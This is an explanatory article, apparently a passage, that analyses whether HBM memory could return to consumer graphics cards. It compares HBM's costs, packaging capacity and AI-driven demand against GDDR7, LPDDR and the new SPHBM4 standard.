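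The memory for a 24 GB card would probably cost more than the lowest price in the range. Eight-layer stacks cost 10–20% more per gigabyte than twelve-layer ones because each stack needs a base die, whatever its capacity (박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*).

### Could HBM get as cheap as GDDR7?

HBM's price has already fallen relative to other memory for some customers. TechInsights reported in the second quarter of 2026 that HBM was selling for nearly the same price per bit as conventional DRAM. 快科技 puts current HBM3E at $12 per gigabyte, so a 24 GB stack costs $288, far less than the same capacity in GDDR7 (eight 3 GB chips).

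But those prices applied only to customers who had reserved HBM under annual contracts, mostly before DDR5 became so expensive. The 2027 contracts largely correct this by raising HBM prices. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) also attributes the increase partly to HBM4's higher production cost.

If HBM and GDDR7 sold for the same price per bit, a wafer of HBM would earn only a third as much as a wafer of GDDR7, assuming that GDDR7 needs about as much silicon per bit as DDR5. Price parity therefore can't last when makers are free to choose what to produce, even after the shortage ends.

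Even parity wouldn't be enough, because HBM also has to make up for the cost of its packaging. Rearranging the formula gives the most that a card maker could pay for a stack without spending more than on GDDR7:

highest stack price = yield × (GDDR7 cost + processor) − processor − packaging

If packaging costs $75, a card maker could pay at most $16–19 per gigabyte for a 24 GB stack before 3 GB GDDR7 chips at July's prices became the cheaper choice. HBM3E's 2027 price is slightly above that limit. If the alternative is 2 GB chips, the limit falls to $6–9. After a glut, it would be at most 50 cents. At the lowest GDDR7 price, the card maker would lose money even if the stack were free.

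HBM is therefore closest to competitive while GDDR7 is scarce. In normal times, buyers would have to pay extra for the bandwidth. In the table, HBM adds about $180–310 to the cost of a 24 GB card after a glut. At gross margins of 50–60%, that would raise the card's price by about $370–780. Some people who run AI models at home would pay that, but few gamers would have a reason to.

### Is there enough packaging capacity?

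Packaging is the easiest obstacle to overcome. Suppose a card has a processor of about 400 square millimetres and one HBM stack. Its interposer would be about 550 square millimetres, and around 100 would fit on a wafer. A million cards a quarter, as many as AMD now sells in total, would take about 3,300 wafers a month. TrendForce expects the industry to have capacity for 275,000 a month by the end of 2027, so the cards would use just over 1% of it.

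Moving every desktop card to HBM would take about 37,000 wafers a month, or 14%, which would be much harder to find. But TrendForce forecasts that packaging capacity will grow faster than HBM capacity in 2027. Some packaging capacity could be idle by the end of that year because there isn't enough HBM to package.

### Would AI companies leave any HBM for gamers?

Accelerator makers currently use less HBM than they would like. 박 reports that, according to industry contacts of the investment bank Cantor, NVIDIA chose eight-layer stacks over twelve-layer ones so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs. TrendForce gives the same explanation for the whole industry and adds that smaller stacks lower the cost of each accelerator.

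If HBM became easier to get, these companies could go back to larger stacks. Assuming eight stacks per GPU, using twelve layers instead of eight would add 96 GB to each GPU. Across 15 million GPUs, that would take 1.44 billion GB, enough for 60 million graphics cards with 24 GB each. Card makers shipped fewer desktop cards than that in 2025, 44.8 million.

AMD has already taken HBM away from a non-consumer product. TechRadar's *AMD abandons HBM for inferior LPDDR5x* reports that AMD is switching its Versal chips, which customers can reconfigure, to LPDDR5X, which significantly reduces their performance. AMD's Instinct accelerators get HBM first because they are more profitable. Radeon cards would have to compete with both product lines for HBM.

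NVIDIA's incentives are similar. Bernstein estimates that a Vera Rubin rack could cost up to $9.1 million, or about $440 per gigabyte of HBM. An RTX 5090 with a 36 GB HBM stack would bring in about $260 per gigabyte at October's US price of $9,400, and $56 at its launch price. This comparison is rough because the rack also contains CPUs, networking and conventional memory, and card makers and shops take part of the RTX 5090's price. But near normal card prices, the difference is too large for these details to matter.

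A card priced at $9,400 could absorb the cost of HBM. At 2027 prices, a 36 GB HBM4 stack and its packaging would make up 10–19% of that price, while the memory alone made up 32% of the Vega 64's price. If HBM did return, it would probably be on a card like this, which many buyers would use for AI.

### A new processor

A graphics processor built for GDDR7 can't use HBM. Its memory circuits send fast signals across several centimetres of circuit board, while HBM4 needs 2,048 slower connections packed much closer together. To switch, a company has to redesign the part of the chip that connects to memory, make new masks, and test the new chip.

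In 2020, AMD made a version of the RX 5700 XT's processor with HBM2 for a single customer, Apple. Apple used it in the MacBook Pro, where low power use and a small circuit board justified a high price. The processor was a separate chip from the one in AMD's desktop cards.

Designing another chip adds a lot to the cost of each card if AMD sells few of them. If the design costs $300 million (an assumed figure) and AMD sells a million cards, that adds $300 per card, before the cost of memory. Splitting the processor into several smaller dies could reduce this. AMD's RX 7900 XTX had its GDDR6 interface on separate dies, and with a similar design AMD could replace only those dies to support HBM and leave the main die largely unchanged.

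The Titan V and the Radeon VII were consumer cards built with server chips. That approach no longer works well because AMD removed the hardware for drawing images from its server accelerators in 2020, and NVIDIA left only a little of it in the H100, its main accelerator of 2022 and 2023.

The next generation of consumer cards, rumoured for 2028, is probably too far along to switch to HBM. Designing a processor typically takes three years or more, so one that AMD or NVIDIA started in 2027 would reach shops in about 2030.

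Using HBM would also change who buys the memory. According to Morales, NVIDIA stopped supplying memory with its graphics processors in late 2025 and left card makers to find their own. The price increases reported in China in July were still for processors and memory together, so the change may not apply everywhere. An HBM stack has to be joined to the processor before a card maker receives it, so NVIDIA would have to buy the memory itself and bear the risk of price changes.

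### What the companies have said

None of the three graphics companies has announced a consumer card with HBM. In early 2026, 3DTested saw no sign of HBM4 moving to gaming cards and wrote that NVIDIA had shown no intention of using the same memory for GeForce cards and AI accelerators. Intel plans to use HBM4 in AI chips, while its Arc gaming cards use GDDR6. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron promote HBM for AI and GDDR7 for graphics.

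The rumours don't suggest a return to HBM either. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super GPUs Reportedly Reach Partners* lists the RTX 5070 Ti Super with 24 GB of GDDR7 and the same 896 GB/s bandwidth as the existing card. If that is right, NVIDIA thinks buyers in this class need more capacity but not more bandwidth.

### What if AI demand collapsed?

HBM's most plausible route back to consumer cards is a crash in AI spending. HBM makers would be left with unsold stacks and might sell them below cost. DRAM shipments are roughly estimated at 14 billion GB per quarter, so HBM's 9% share is about 1.3 billion GB. Four weeks of unsold HBM output would be enough for around 16 million 24 GB cards.

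Older HBM could become available even without a crash. As accelerators move to HBM4 and HBM4E, memory makers may have too few customers for their HBM3E production lines. A single HBM3E stack delivers nearly 1.2 TB/s, about a third more than the RTX 5070 Ti's memory, and that would be plenty of bandwidth for a mid-priced card.

New kinds of AI chips could also reduce demand for HBM. TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU, a chip for running trained models that uses fast static RAM instead of HBM. NVIDIA paid $20 billion for the technology and made the chip part of its Vera Rubin platform. But static RAM takes up a lot of silicon. Storing 70 GB of model weights would take about 3.4 trillion transistors, spread over many chips. The LPU will probably take over some of the work of running models without replacing HBM in most accelerators.

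Timing is the main problem with relying on a surplus. A graphics company can't use cheap stacks without a processor that connects to them, and it would have to start designing one years before it knew whether a surplus was coming. Memory makers can move wafers from HBM to conventional DRAM within months, so the surplus could be gone before the first card was ready. The company would also need a steady supply for as long as it sold the card.

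The same crash would also free up wafers for GDDR7. GDDR7 prices would then return to a level at which HBM isn't worth packaging, even if the HBM itself were free.

Some surplus stacks may not suit a graphics card. In September 2026, NVIDIA announced its own version of HBM, called NVHBM. *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (Amir, 2026) notes that almost nobody is allowed to buy it. If manufacturers customise more of their HBM for one company's processors, other companies could use less of it.

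Home users would be more likely to get HBM in second-hand accelerators, where the memory is already connected to a processor that can use it. Many of these need special circuit boards, a lot of power and loud cooling, and they can't run games properly. But they could appeal to people who want to run large language models at home.

### Faster GDDR7 and LPDDR

The alternatives to HBM are improving too. The table shows the bandwidth of memory types that could give a card about 24 GB.

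| Memory | Interface width | Data rate per wire | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7, eight 3 GB chips | 256 bits | 28 Gbit/s | 896 GB/s |
| GDDR7, twelve 2 GB chips | 384 bits | 28 Gbit/s | 1,344 GB/s |
| Faster GDDR7, eight 3 GB chips | 256 bits | 48 Gbit/s | 1,536 GB/s |
| LPDDR6 | 512 bits | 14.4 Gbit/s | 922 GB/s |
| One HBM3E stack | 1,024 bits | 9.2 Gbit/s | 1,178 GB/s |
| One HBM4 stack | 2,048 bits | 8 Gbit/s | 2,048 GB/s |
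| One SPHBM4 stack | 512 bits | 22.4–46 Gbit/s | 1,434–2,944 GB/s |

With SK hynix's 48 Gbit/s GDDR7, a card with eight chips would have 86% of the RTX 5090's bandwidth, and a card with sixteen would reach 3,072 GB/s, more than a standard HBM4 stack. Card makers could keep using ordinary circuit boards, although the processor would need memory circuits fast enough for the new chips. GDDR7 cards can also have a lot of memory, such as the RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB.

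Micron may be developing GDDR that is stacked like HBM. KitGuru's *Micron reportedly developing vertically stacked GDDR to rival HBM in AI Workloads* describes GDDR dies stacked in one package, which would need no interposer. Micron hasn't announced such a product. Stacking would add to the cost, and gamers might have to compete with AI buyers for the memory, since the report presents it as suitable for both AI and mid-range graphics cards.

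LPDDR is slower per wire but uses little power, and designers can make up for the lower speed with a wide interface. Notebookcheck gives a data rate of 14.4 Gbit/s for SK hynix's LPDDR6, so an interface with 512 data wires would provide slightly more bandwidth than the RTX 5070 Ti has. Apple uses this approach in its M3 Ultra processor, which reaches 819 GB/s with LPDDR5. Intel chose 160 GB of LPDDR5X for Crescent Island, a data-centre GPU it announced in 2025.

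LPDDR's large capacity can make up for its lower bandwidth when running AI models at home, especially models that use only some of their weights for each token. But LPDDR is also in short supply, because AI servers use large quantities of it.

### HBM without an interposer

In July 2026, JEDEC published the standard for SPHBM4, or Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory. It uses the same memory dies as HBM4 on a new base die, which sends the signals from every four internal data wires over one external wire running four times as fast. The stack then needs 512 external data wires instead of 2,048, so its contacts can be further apart.

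As a result, the stack can sit on an organic substrate, the ordinary base of a chip package, up to 20 millimetres from the processor. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains that the processor can be mounted on the same substrate. JEDEC says the longer distance may also leave room for more stacks.

SPHBM4 removes the need for an interposer, but it uses as much memory silicon as HBM4. In *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, Tom's Hardware expects the base die to cost more than HBM4's because it has to handle much faster signals and correct errors in them, which also adds a few nanoseconds of delay. Tom's Hardware expects the first products to run below the maximum speed and describes SPHBM4 as a niche technology.

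If SPHBM4 reduced packaging costs from $75 to $30 per card, a card maker could pay $8–11 per gigabyte for a 24 GB stack without spending more than it would on 2 GB GDDR7 chips at July's prices. But HBM4 will cost $24–44 per gigabyte in 2027. After a glut, the card maker could pay only $1–2.40 per gigabyte, while HBM would still cost at least $7.50. An earlier Tom's Hardware article also warned that replacing many GDDR7 chips with one SPHBM4 stack might increase costs.
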